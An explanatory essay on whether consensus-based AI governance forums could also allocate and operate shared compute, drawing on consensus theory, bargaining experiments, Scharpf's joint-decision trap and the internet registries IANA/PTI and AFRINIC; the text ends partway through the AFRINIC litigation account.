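# Can consensus-based AI governance groups also distribute compute?

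## What would it mean for an AI governance group to distribute compute?

AI governance is the set of norms, institutions and policies that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of it happens in groups whose main power is to convene parties to exchange views, agree on aims or write common rules. These groups usually produce a text. They include UN forums such as the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026; intergovernmental organisations such as the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025; and industry associations such as the Frontier Model Forum, where leading AI companies compare safety practices.

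Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes as chips, time on someone else's machines, or cloud credits. A governance group that distributed compute would have two jobs besides convening people. The first is allocation, which means deciding how much of a limited resource each applicant or country gets. The second is operation, which means running the machines, accounts, schedules, support and billing. A group can be very good at convening and have no experience of either. It is an open question whether one group can do all three without deadlock and without losing the trust of the people it brings together.

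It is also a fairly new one. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that at the Global Dialogue, the UN Secretary-General asked for greater access for the billions of people AI has so far left out, and participants wanted a shift from abstract ethics to concrete implementation. The same month, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommended public computing facilities with an explicit mandate to serve developing countries, funded partly by development banks and donors. A Global Fund for AI has also been proposed. The UN's own role is also under discussion. Its member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a framework for digital cooperation, by consensus in 2024 and are due to review it in 2027. Schoemaker (2026) writes in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that the compact gives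 the UN an important convening role, and the scope of the review could settle how far that role extends.

### Deciding by consensus

Many convening groups prefer consensus to voting. Under consensus, a proposal passes when no participant maintains a serious objection. Groups differ on how serious an objection must be to block a proposal, and on who judges that.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish technical standards, define consensus in their shared rules of procedure as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests" (ISO/IEC, 2026). The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity", which would let a single no stop a proposal.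 When someone objects, the committee's leaders first decide whether the objection comes from an important part of the interests at stake. If it doesn't, they record it and carry on. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but the proposal can go ahead even if they fail, though the objector can appeal.

Later in the same process, once a committee has reached consensus on a draft, national standards bodies vote on it, and the notion of sustained opposition no longer applies. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (countries that take an active part in the committee) are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. If only participating members vote, with 21 for and nine against, the draft meets the first condition with 70% in favour but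 fails because 30% are against. The committee must still respond to the comments submitted with the nine negative votes.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical protocols for the internet, takes the distinction further by working by "rough consensus". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that full consensus would be ideal, but requiring it would let one stubborn person halt everything by repeating "No!". So the chair of a working group may declare rough consensus once the group has properly considered an objection and has either answered it or decided that the problem isn't bad enough to stop for. Resnick advises chairs to ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?" and then ask for reasons, because asking whether everyone is happy with A only invites people to list what they dislike.

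Head counts matter little in this scheme, and in two of Resnick's examples a vote would have produced the opposite result. In the first, a hundred participants support a protocol and a handful point out that it will congest the network. If nobody answers them, there is not even rough consensus. In the second, a small group of experts considers one member's favourite algorithm and rejects it. That member then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues from the same company, to write in and object. The chair asks each of them for a new reason and gets no reply. The consensus stands, with five people for it and a hundred against.

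Resnick describes an ideal and complains that practice has drifted from it. IETF chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against a choice to avoid counting hands, but some of them then treat the louder hum as the winner.

An ISO/IEC committee may note a minor party's objection and move on, whereas according to Resnick, one unanswered technical objection blocks the IETF even if the person who raised it has left the discussion. Both systems give the chair a lot of discretion. That is tolerable when the dispute is about whether a protocol works, because other engineers can check the chair's reasoning. It is less clear how a chair should handle an objection from a member who wanted a larger share of compute.

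### What kind of resource compute is

Thousands of companies can follow the same technical standard without using it up, but compute is rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for everyone else. A chip can do only so much work in an hour, and its users have to divide that capacity between them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) contrasts compute with data and algorithms, which people can easily copy after publication. Whoever holds the chip can also shut others out, if necessary by unplugging it.

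Compute is also easy to measure. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit) in use for one hour. A cluster of 1,000 chips running nonstop for 30 days provides 720,000 GPU-hours. If a group awards 40,000 of them, anyone, including rejected applicants, can work out that 680,000 remain. But chips differ in speed, memory and how fast they pass data to one another, so an hour on an old chip is worth less than an hour on a new one.

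Analysts handle this by measuring all compute in units of one chip model. The research group Epoch AI counts in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. By its count, which does not capture every owner, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A governance group that wanted to distribute compute would probably end up buying or accepting it from companies whose conduct it also hopes to influence.

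The scarcity of compute varies over time. H100 rents had risen 40% by April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In August, Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for the following year and said it could have doubled its revenue if its suppliers had been able to keep up. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, estimated the shortfall at roughly $100 billion of equipment and found delivery times of up to a year. By late November, the shortage had given way, at least for a while, to a sudden oversupply, with unsold servers and falling rental rates, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

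A compute glut would make a distributing body's job easier but not unnecessary. Cheaper GPU-hours still cost money, and Sastry and colleagues observe that universities and nonprofits often struggle to get enough of them when bidding against richer buyers. A body that offers compute below the market price should also expect more requests than it can meet in most years, regardless of market conditions.

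### Allocation as a tool of governance

The idea of allocation as a distinct way to govern AI through compute comes from Sastry and colleagues. They argue that policymakers can use compute to see who is building what (visibility), make actors comply with rules (enforcement), and steer AI by changing which people and projects have computing power (allocation). Their standard example of allocation is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), through which the US government gives researchers access to computing.

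Sastry and colleagues define compute allocation broadly. It includes favouring beneficial projects, such as those in public health or cyberdefence, redistributing compute between and within countries, speeding up or slowing down the whole field, and pooling compute in one joint international project. Redistribution can also be hostile, as when export controls on chips keep compute away from rivals. People now mostly ask governance groups to help countries or researchers with little compute get more. For poorer countries, Sastry and colleagues suggest technical and financial help to build their own data centres, large facilities built jointly by several states, and, as the quickest option, reserving a fraction of existing capacity at subsidised prices. They expect the building projects to take years to make much difference.

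They acknowledge several weaknesses. Many economists think giving people money is better in theory than giving them goods, and compute isn't an obvious exception. Machine time does little for a laboratory without the staff to use it. Someone also has to check that it reaches the intended recipients. Fairness can conflict with control, because states with strong administrations are better able to prevent misuse of the chips but tend to be richer already.

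Sastry and colleagues leave open who should allocate compute. They use "policymaker" for governments, AI companies, standard-setting bodies and international coalitions alike. That is reasonable in a survey of options, but a ministry with a budget and a forum that works by consensus are very different bodies to put in charge of a stock of GPU-hours.

Several later proposals for international compute governance focus on restriction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several, including an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a "pause button" that would cap how much computation anyone could use. All remain ideas or early negotiations, and they depend on technology that isn't ready, such as reliable meters inside the chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained.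 Distributing machine time doesn't require that technology, because computing centres already meter their users, so the hard part is deciding who gets the time.

### The steps of distribution

Suppose a cloud company offers a governance group the 1,000 chips for 30 days, and a laboratory that studies crop disease asks for 40,000 GPU-hours, or about 56 chips for the month. Seven steps lie between the offer and the laboratory's first result. Some are rule-making, which applies to everyone in advance, some are case decisions about a particular applicant, and some are technical service.

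| Step | What someone has to settle | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining capacity | Who supplies the chips, credits or money, and on what conditions | Technical service (purchasing and contracts), with rule-making where donors attach conditions |
| Setting eligibility rules | Who may apply, for which uses, up to what size | Rule-making |
| Judging applications | Whether the crop project qualifies, and how it compares with the rest | Case decision |
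| Awarding | Whether the laboratory gets 40,000 hours, 20,000 or none | Case decision |
| Scheduling and running | When each job runs, on which machines, with what support | Technical service |
| Auditing | Whether the laboratory used the hours as it promised | Case decision, resting on technical records |
| Hearing appeals | Whether a refusal or a penalty was right under the rules | Case decision |

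Only the rule-making looks much like what a convening group already does. Members can argue for a year about whether startups should be eligible, and a compromise wording may satisfy most of them. Case decisions are harder to handle this way because they come in batches, have deadlines, and affect specific applicants. A common arrangement is to have an independent panel of experts with no stake in the outcome assess applications before anyone makes an award. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* recommends independent review along with transparent eligibility criteria.

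These tasks overlap in a few places. The cloud company's offer is an in-kind contribution, a gift of goods or services in place of money, and such gifts can come with conditions. If the company says its chips are for health research only, it has set an eligibility rule before the group has met, and that rule excludes the crop laboratory. When the machines are full, scheduling becomes a small allocation that no committee has approved, because whoever orders the queue decides which projects finish before the 30 days run out. Auditing needs the operator's usage logs, but someone other than the operator may have to judge whether a departure from the plan was cheating or ordinary research.

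One body doesn't have to take every step. A group could write the eligibility rules, let a panel decide awards, and appoint an operating entity, an organisation that runs a service under rules set by another body. Existing programmes divide the work in different ways. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how national centres in EuroHPC, the European Union's shared supercomputing programme, work under a coordinating body at Union level. The same paper classes the American resource as only partly a commons because administrators, not the community of users, decide eligibility and allocation.

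### Three kinds of governance conflict

When one group takes on several of these steps, trouble can arise in three ways.

The people who allocate compute may stand to gain from their decisions. For example, a professor may sit on the award committee when her own laboratory has applied. Or a seat may belong to the cloud company that gave the credits, which would like the winners to become paying customers once the credits run out. The usual remedy is recusal, which means stepping out of a decision in which one has an interest. That works well enough for one professor, but if the committee consists of countries that all want a share, recusal could leave nobody to decide.

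A committee with nothing to gain can still end up judging its own work. Suppose it writes a rule that projects must serve the "public interest", rejects a startup under that rule, and then hears the startup's appeal. Even if every member is honest, the startup is asking them to find that their own rule was vague or that they misread it, so it has little reason to expect a fresh look. Recusal doesn't help, because the whole committee wrote the rule.

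Disputes over shares can also spoil the group's other work. For example, two countries might each ask for 100,000 GPU-hours when only 100,000 are left, and one of them gets 70,000. At the next meeting, the disappointed delegation objects to an unrelated text on reporting AI accidents, then drops the objection after a private promise of a bigger award next year. Resnick calls this sort of exchange horse-trading and would keep it out of consensus decisions, because both sides drop their objections without getting them answered. Even if an impartial panel made the award fairly and allowed a proper appeal, the trade would leave any real flaw in the accident-reporting text uncorrected.

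## Why might handing out compute harm a group that works by consensus, and what might it gain?

When a group only writes texts, a member who objects can improve the text or stop it. Once the group has GPU-hours to give away, the member can also offer to drop the objection in exchange for some of them, which is what the delegation that held up the text on AI accidents was doing. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in federal states, the European Community and laboratory bargaining games. Much of their work applies to compute, though none of it is about chips.

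### What a veto is worth

Buchanan and Tullock (1962) make the classic economic case against unanimity in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. They ask what proportion of a group should have to agree before the group can act. Requiring more agreement protects each member from decisions that hurt her, and unanimity protects her completely because she can block anything. But requiring more agreement also raises decision-making costs, the time and effort members spend reaching agreement.

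These costs arise even when everyone stands to gain. Usually many deals would leave all members better off, and each divides the gain differently. So each member has a reason to hide how much she wants a deal and to hold out for a bigger share. Whatever she wins this way comes from the other members, so the group gains nothing from the effort. Under majority rule, the others can seek another member's vote if she asks for too much, but under unanimity they need her agreement.

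A small step away from unanimity helps a lot. In some towns, it takes 20% of the property owners in an area to block an exception to the zoning rules. Buchanan and Tullock point out that even a stubborn owner there will tend to accept reasonable compensation, because she can't be sure that enough neighbours would join her protest.

They expect rational members to reach a deal eventually rather than deadlock permanently, after spending more on it than they should have. Delay itself wastes compute because nobody can store unused machine time. If a group has 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, it loses 72,000 GPU-hours, a tenth of the total, for every three days of argument.

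Buchanan and Tullock also expect groups of similar people to reach agreement with less time and effort. So a rule close to unanimity is hardest for divided groups to work under, but their members fear one another's decisions too much to accept anything else. A forum that includes both the United States and China is in roughly that position.

### Counting objections

We can roughly estimate how a group's size affects its chance of reaching consensus. If each of n members independently objects to a proposed allocation with probability p, the chance that nobody objects is (1 − p)^n. The table below shows this chance when p is 5%, along with the chance of passing under the 20% rule from the zoning example.

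| Members | Chance that nobody objects | Chance that fewer than a fifth object |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 91% |
| 29 | 23% | 99.7% |
| 193 | 0.005% | almost 100% |

In a group of 193 members, the size of the UN, about ten would object to a typical proposal. For an even chance that nobody objects, each member's probability of objecting would have to fall to about one in 280. Under the 20% rule, a larger group is more likely to reach agreement, because the proportion of objectors settles near 5% as the group grows. Most consensus groups fall between the two columns, since a chair can often set a minor objection aside.

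Real members don't object independently, though, since governments often act in blocs. If the 193 countries formed five blocs and each bloc had a 5% chance of objecting, the chance of no objection would be 77%. A fixed pool of compute also links members' objections, because giving one country more hours to win its support means giving another fewer, which makes that country more likely to object. Chairs also anticipate many objections and change the proposal before they present it.

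The value of p depends on the decision rule. *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013) reports an experiment with 48 students at Oxford, half of whom played under majority rule and half under unanimity. Groups of three had £20 to divide. If a proposed split failed, the sum shrank by 10% and the group tried again. In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% passed under unanimity.

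Part of that gap exists because three votes are harder to get than two. But individual players were also more likely to reject low offers under unanimity. In theory, a player should be roughly indifferent between accepting 30% of the money and waiting for the next round. Players rejected offers at about that level 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% of the time under majority rule. The rule made no difference to how often they rejected better offers. Miller and Vanberg suspect that players accept poor offers under majority rule because they fear getting nothing in the next round, a fear that players with a veto don't have.

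These were small groups of strangers who played for small sums and could not talk to each other. Two further experiments relaxed some of those limits. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, players could talk before each proposal, but the game might end while they talked. Unanimity led to longer talks. Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. The extra delay from unanimity was no more pronounced in larger groups, although they had expected it to be and the formula implies it should be. The formula seems to get the direction right but overstate the delay in large groups.

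In the first experiment, 78% of the proposals made under majority rule in the last ten periods gave one of the three players nothing. Under unanimity, nearly every proposal gave each player at least 30%. This counts in favour of consensus if a compute programme is meant to reach countries that others tend to leave out.

### The joint-decision trap

These games ended once the players agreed, but a governance group has to live with its agreements for years. *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) argues that unanimity does most of its harm in such lasting arrangements. It compares West Germany's federal system with the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. In both, member governments took part directly in central decisions and had to agree unanimously or nearly so.

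The trap comes from what happens when members fail to agree. If governments can't agree to found a joint programme, each carries on alone, so they join only if they expect to gain. Once the programme is running, the existing policy continues unless members agree to change it. A single member who likes that policy can then keep it in place, even if the reasons for it have disappeared.

Scharpf gives the example of a West German programme in which the federal government and the states jointly subsidised industry in weak regions. At first, they managed to agree on economic criteria and statistical methods for choosing those regions. After a recession began in 1974, unemployment in some old industrial areas rose well above that in many of the subsidised rural areas, but the governments could not agree to move the money. Instead, the federal government paid for extra programmes in regions that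 depended on cars, steel and shipbuilding, while the old subsidies continued.

A compute programme's priorities could likewise become hard to change. Suppose a group decides to favour climate modelling, and three years later most members would rather use the machines for vaccine design. The governments whose climate laboratories benefit could block the change by withholding their consent.

A formal right to vote may not prevent this. West German ministries sought near-unanimous agreement even where the law allowed a majority to decide, and states that would have gained from a vote still declined to side with the federal government against the others. Scharpf attributes this to the members' shared interest in keeping their vetoes.

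He also distinguishes between problem solving, in which members look for the best way to reach a common goal, and bargaining, in which each member accepts only a deal that leaves it at least as well off as no deal. The IETF usually asks objectors for technical reasons, in an attempt to stay with problem solving. Scharpf thinks this works only if members can keep the discussion of common goals separate from the question of who gets what. If they distrust how the group shares things out, they will use their vetoes over substantive decisions to improve their shares. This is the main theoretical reason for keeping allocation out of a convening group.

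Scharpf excludes from his theory one-off decisions, arrangements that members can easily leave, and clubs whose members have complementary interests and low costs. A later review, *Fritz W. Scharpf, "The Joint-Decision Trap"*, credits his article with important insights into European decision-making but finds that it leaves many aspects unexplained. Most AI forums are easy to leave, so the trap would not apply to them today. Distributing compute could change that, because a government can't leave without cutting off any of its universities that depend on the group's machines.

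### Why shares drift towards equality

Members who can't agree who deserves more tend to fall back on a formula that nobody has to defend. Scharpf found two such rules in the West German programmes. All states had to benefit equally by some simple measure, such as population or, for road money, the number of registered cars. Where that was impossible, every state had to receive at least as much as before in absolute terms.

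The results were often poor. No state wanted to lose its share of the hospital funds, so states kept investing in hospitals even where they already had enough. Farm subsidies favoured the large northern farms over the poorer southern hill regions. The agriculture ministers could not redirect the money, even though their own evaluation group had found that it did not match the need. Some of the poorest states could not claim their shares during the recession because they had to provide matching funds.

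If 20 members split a pool of 1,000,000 GPU-hours equally, each gets 50,000 hours, or about 69 chips for 30 days. No member could run a 200,000-hour project alone, although the whole pool could support five such projects. Four members could combine their shares, but they would have to negotiate over whose project goes first. A member with no laboratory ready to use its hours has little reason to give them back.

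The rule that nobody may lose causes more trouble when a 21st member joins. Equal shares would fall to 47,619 hours, so each existing member would have to give up 2,381. If they refuse, the newcomer gets nothing until somebody adds more compute to the pool.

Equal shares can still be sensible. If the aim is to train students in every member country, 20 small grants may do more good than five large ones, and a fixed formula spares the group a lot of negotiation. The loss from equal shares depends on how many good projects need more than one share.

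### Donors, vendors and the chair

Suppliers of GPU-hours can usually leave more easily than the members who depend on them. Scharpf observes that a threat to leave works only if others believe it. Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher both won significant changes in European policy with such threats, but they are unlikely to work for a country that everyone knows needs the Community. A cloud company that donates credits can decline to renew them. Members who want the credits to continue may therefore soften a text the company would dislike, even if the company has no vote and makes no explicit threat.

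Dependence can also hurt the donor. The West German federal government needed agreement more urgently than the states did, and it often paid for their support. Its share of total tax revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983. A government that has tied its reputation to an international compute fund might likewise have to pay more at each renewal.

The chair and the secretariat may lose their reputation for neutrality if they also hand out compute. Delegates can compare a draft text with what they said in the meeting, but a rejected applicant rarely sees the competing applications, so she can't easily tell a fair refusal from a biased one. If the same officials later decide that her government's objection to a text is too minor to block it, she may doubt that decision too. Such doubt could do a lot of harm because consensus procedures leave much to the chair's judgement. This argument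 is plausible, but less research supports it than the argument about vetoes.

### What the group could gain

Handing out compute might help a forum address two concerns recorded in *International AI Institutions*, the Institute for Law and AI's review of proposals for new AI bodies. The first is that broad consensus bodies are slow and may reach only "lowest-common-denominator" agreements, which have little force if they aren't binding. The second is that AI initiatives often invite participants from the Global South without giving them the resources to take part meaningfully.

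The incentive argument is central to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The paper proposes an international agency that would set safety standards for the most advanced AI, monitor compliance, and promote research and shared access. The agency would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy, guards against military ones, and includes 92% of UN member states. A separate treaty would stop participating countries from exporting large quantities of the best chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's standards. States couldn't stock up once and then ignore the rules, because new generations of chips soon make the old ones uncompetitive.

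Belfield acknowledges that such a treaty would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, and that excluded countries could see it as unfair. Unlike a compute pool, the treaty would give complying countries permission to import chips, which they would presumably have to pay for. Except in a shortage, allowing Brazil to import chips doesn't reduce what is left for Indonesia, so neither has much reason to block the other. The proposal supports making access depend on good conduct, but it doesn't show that members should decide on one another's shares.

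The incentive also has to be big enough to influence the recipient. At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, the 50,000 hours from the equal split are worth $150,000. That is a lot for a university laboratory but too little to persuade a government to rewrite its AI laws.

A smaller but more realistic gain is that the group could offer compute in exchange for particular agreements. Scharpf notes that governments with no interest in a joint arrangement will stay out unless others compensate them. The European Community rested partly on such a deal, in which West Germany accepted an expensive common farm policy in exchange for a common market for its industrial goods. A country with almost no AI industry might agree to report AI accidents in return for compute.

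Resnick's case against horse-trading doesn't rule out every such deal, because some objections are about cost. If a country opposes a reporting duty because it can't afford the staff, giving it resources addresses the objection.

But side payments don't always work. Scharpf doubts that they can make up for a loss of sovereignty or for losses that nobody can estimate in advance. They can also be hard to stop. By 1984, the common farm policy took up 65% of the Community's spending and was producing large surpluses, but changing it required the consent of the governments that benefited.

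### Letting users help make the rules

Another argument for combining the functions comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that local people shared, some of them for centuries. From the cases that lasted, she drew eight design principles:

- The group defines who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
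- Rules suit local conditions, and what users take is in proportion to what they contribute.
- Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and increase with repeated or serious violations.
- Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
- Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise.
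- Larger systems have several layers of organisation, with small groups nested inside bigger ones.

The principle that users should help change the rules counts against leaving everything to outside experts. Researchers who use a cluster know, for example, whether the smallest award is large enough to train anything useful. Internet address registries apply the same principle by having network operators help write the rules for giving out addresses.

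Delegates to an AI forum differ greatly from the farmers and fishers Ostrom studied, who depended on the resource for their income and often maintained it themselves. Many delegates will never use the cluster, and a donor pays for it, so it is hard to match benefits to contributions. Ostrom's principle that users should help make the rules would give laboratories more of a say over compute than foreign ministries. The principle is also about making rules, which a laboratory can help do without judging its competitors' applications.

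### What separation costs

Handing allocation to an outside panel also means that members can no longer block awards they dislike, though they spend less time haggling. This is a milder form of a tradeoff that Buchanan and Tullock describe. They remark that a group spends the least time and effort on decisions when one person decides for everybody, but that no member should accept this if she fears decisions that would harm her.

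More bodies also need more coordination. If the group changes its eligibility rules in March, the panel may still be reviewing applications under the old rules, and the operator may have already promised the machines until December. At $3 per GPU-hour, the pool of 1,000,000 GPU-hours is worth $3 million, and ten additional staff at $100,000 each would cost a third of that.

Accountability can suffer too. When a laboratory gets its machine time late, the group can blame the panel, the panel can blame the operator, and the operator can blame the donor. Scharpf saw something similar in the West German programmes, where shared responsibility blunted voters' frustration with poor results. There, though, several governments made decisions jointly. If each body has a clearly defined task, it should be easier to tell who failed.

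### Are the two functions compatible?

*International AI Institutions* addresses this question but doesn't settle it. It sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, including political consensus-building and the distribution of benefits or access. It lists four possible hybrids for further research. One is a scientific consortium that would build scientific consensus, run joint research and distribute the benefits. Another would combine control over access with measures against proliferation. The other two are a forum for scientific and political consensus and a regulator that also monitors compliance.

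None of the four both builds political consensus and hands out benefits. This is weak evidence against combining the two, because the list is explicitly incomplete and its omissions are unexplained. Elsewhere, the review cites Ho and colleagues, who describe four institutional models, one of which would use access to AI to draw states into a governance regime. The review also leaves open whether new AI institutions should decide by consensus or by majority.

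### When each argument holds

Hold-outs are most dangerous when the supply of compute is fixed, because a group with a growing supply can serve newcomers without cutting anyone's share. Scharpf sees steady growth as the best chance for members to agree on fair rules, which might then survive leaner years.

Unanimity can even be the better rule when the amount to be shared is growing. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) describes Eraslan and Merlo's theoretical result that majorities may settle too early when waiting would bring more to share. Suppose three members can divide 900,000 GPU-hours now or 1,200,000 next year. If they wait, each can expect 400,000 on average. Under majority rule, two of them can take 450,000 each today and leave the third with nothing, so they don't wait. Under unanimity, they wait, because no division of 900,000 gives all three at least 400,000. The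 argument applies to money or to credits that don't expire, but not to installed chips, because their unused hours are lost while the members wait.

The effect on the group also depends heavily on whether members write general rules or decide individual cases. One agreed rule can settle hundreds of applications, and members who don't yet know whom it will favour have less reason to fight over it. This advantage shrinks if there are few likely applicants and everyone knows who they are. Rules can also become outdated, as the West German criteria for regional aid did. A group could let its rules expire after two years unless members renew them, so that nobody could preserve an old rule by refusing to agree to a change, but a single member could then end the programme by refusing to renew the rules.

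Most of the case against combining the functions assumes that members are also applicants. A group of AI companies that gave compute to outside academics wouldn't have to divide it among its members, although the companies might still prefer research that doesn't embarrass them. Governments are in a harder position, because their universities apply even if the governments don't. Many of the countries that most need compute are also members of the UN, with a say in the UN's decisions. Barring them from decisions about compute would remove a conflict of interest, but it would also make their participation superficial, which critics of AI governance already complain about.

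## What happened when internet bodies ran the registries of names and addresses?

For decades, the network operators who help write the rules for internet addresses have also applied for addresses under those rules. Their organisations are the closest long-running precedent for a consensus group that distributes compute. Most have done the job without much trouble, but the African registry has been in receivership, under a court-appointed outsider, since September 2023.

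### What the IANA functions are

The internet works only if names and numbers are unique. If two networks used the same address, traffic meant for one could arrive at the other, so somebody has to keep the master lists. Engineers call this work the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority.

The lists fall into three groups. Domain names include the root zone, which tells computers where to look up names ending in .com or .ke. Number resources are mainly large blocks of addresses, which go to five regional registries. Protocol parameters are the code numbers in technical standards, such as port 443 for secure web traffic. According to IANA's *Governance*, a separate community makes policy for each group. The names community works through the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian nonprofit, the numbers community through the regional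 registries, and the protocols community through the IETF.

Keeping these lists is more like running a land registry than sharing out land. When Kenya changes the servers listed for .ke, Uganda loses nothing. Scarcity is mostly a problem one level down, where the regional registries give addresses to individual networks.

### Why the operator became a separate company

Until 2016, ICANN performed the IANA functions under an agreement with the US Commerce Department. In March 2014, the department announced that it would give up its oversight and asked ICANN to convene the people affected to plan a replacement. The department would not accept a government or an intergovernmental organisation in its place. According to the IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal* (2015), thirty people from 13 communities coordinated the work, and the names, numbers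 and protocols communities each wrote a plan using its own version of consensus.

The numbers and protocols communities were happy for ICANN to keep running their registries. They made their policies outside ICANN and relied on their right to choose another operator if it did badly. The names community was in a weaker position because it made its policies inside ICANN. Once the US government ended its oversight, ICANN would host the rule-making, run the service and judge its own performance.

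The names community therefore proposed moving the IANA staff, records and know-how into a new nonprofit affiliate, now called Public Technical Identifiers (PTI). ICANNWiki gives two reasons for making PTI a separate legal entity. ICANN could sign a contract with it, which an organisation can't meaningfully do with one of its own departments, and the community could later detach it from ICANN.

PTI took over from ICANN's IANA department on 1 October 2016, with the same people doing the same work. All three communities had been satisfied with the department, so the change was a precaution rather than a response to poor service. That may be why it went smoothly, since nobody had an old award to defend or a grievance to settle.

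### How separate PTI is

ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) bars PTI's staff from publicly proposing or promoting policies on the naming function, although they may supply facts and describe their experience. They can't change the policies they apply, and they must treat customers consistently and neutrally. PTI must also keep serving a customer that is in a contract dispute with ICANN. A compute programme could copy this last rule, so that a university's jobs aren't delayed because its government blocked a text.

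PTI reports monthly on whether it has met its service targets. A Customer Standing Committee analyses the reports, publishes its findings and can demand remedies. If the remedies fail, it can take the problem to ICANN's policy councils for country-code and generic domains. The 2015 proposal also provided for periodic and special reviews by a multistakeholder team, which can recommend a separation process. That process could end with ICANN terminating the contract or not renewing it.

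ICANN still has firm control of PTI. It is PTI's sole member, which in a nonprofit is roughly like owning all the shares. ICANN's *Introduction to PTI (Public Technical Identifiers)* (2016) describes a board with three members from ICANN or PTI and two from the community. PTI needs ICANN's approval to replace its general manager, its security director or even its conflict-of-interest officer.

PTI is therefore legally separate from ICANN but not independent of it. The contract, the monthly reports and the published board decisions would make it harder for ICANN to hide any pressure on PTI, and the names community would have a procedure for leaving. PTI still runs the service after ten years, which is a good record, but its staff have little discretion because they check whether a request meets a documented policy. A panel choosing between a crop-disease project and a flood-forecasting project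 has far more room to favour someone, so it would need to be more independent of the group than PTI is of ICANN.

### How a regional registry hands out addresses

The older kind of internet address, IPv4, is a string of 32 ones and zeros, so only about 4.3 billion can exist. The supply of the newer kind, IPv6, is practically unlimited, but many networks still need IPv4 addresses to reach the rest of the internet. The five regional registries, each covering roughly a continent, distribute IPv4 addresses. The African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC), a nonprofit company in Mauritius with more than 2,000 members, is the registry for Africa and the Indian Ocean.

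A registry splits the work between a community, a staff and a board. Anyone can join the community, including people who hold no addresses. Participants propose policies and debate them on public mailing lists and at open meetings, and the chairs decide whether there is consensus. Staff apply the policies to each request. Organisations that hold addresses can become members, who pay fees and elect most of the board. At AFRINIC, the policy working group also picks its own co-chairs by consensus, while members vote for the governance committee, according to AFRINIC's *Call for Volunteers on the Nomination Committee 2026*.

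This arrangement keeps individual requests out of the consensus process. AFRINIC's "soft landing" policy, for example, tightened the limits on new allocations as the pool of IPv4 addresses ran down. In the final phase, a network can get at most 1,024 addresses at a time. The community had to argue about that number, but staff could then apply it to everybody without a meeting to decide whether a Kenyan provider deserved more than a Ghanaian one. The limit has the same drawback Scharpf found in equal shares, because 1,024 addresses may be plenty for a small town's provider but far too few for a national mobile network.

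The division also has a weak point, because a company that receives addresses can then vote for the board, which oversees the staff who may later have to take those addresses back.

### What happened at AFRINIC

When the North American registry ran out of IPv4 addresses in 2015, AFRINIC, the African registry, became the only one that could still allocate them freely. Networks elsewhere were starting to buy addresses from one another, so anyone who could get African addresses for a registry's modest fees and use them outside Africa stood to make a lot of money.

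The first scandal broke in 2019, when an independent researcher and South African journalists reported that large numbers of AFRINIC's addresses had gone to people with no right to them, apparently with help from inside the registry. AFRINIC's own audit later put the total at about four million.

The larger dispute concerned addresses that AFRINIC had allocated openly. Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles-registered company controlled by the businessman Lu Heng, held 6.2 million of them. At an illustrative price of $25 each, they would be worth $155 million. In June 2020, AFRINIC asked the company to explain suspected breaches of its contract. AFRINIC concluded in a March 2021 letter, *IPv4 Number Resources Allocated to Cloud Innovation Ltd*, that the addresses were serving other regions.

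Cloud Innovation disputes AFRINIC's authority to police where addresses are used. Lu, in *IP for Africa, Not Africa for AFRINIC*, argues that registries should keep accurate records and not regulate the ownership, movement or commercial use of addresses. The facts about location look fairly clear. CircleID's *AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa Linked to a Single Company* reports measurements linking Cloud Innovation to 81% of the AFRINIC IPv4 addresses detected outside Africa. But location alone doesn't prove a breach, which depends on what the contract and the policies required.

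In 2021, AFRINIC moved to end Cloud Innovation's membership, and the company went to court. That July, the Supreme Court of Mauritius froze up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts while Cloud Innovation pursued a claim for damages. The freeze lasted until October. Lu and his associates had brought more than 25 lawsuits against AFRINIC by August 2022, according to the registry (AFRINIC, 2022), which regards most of the litigation as a response to its investigation.

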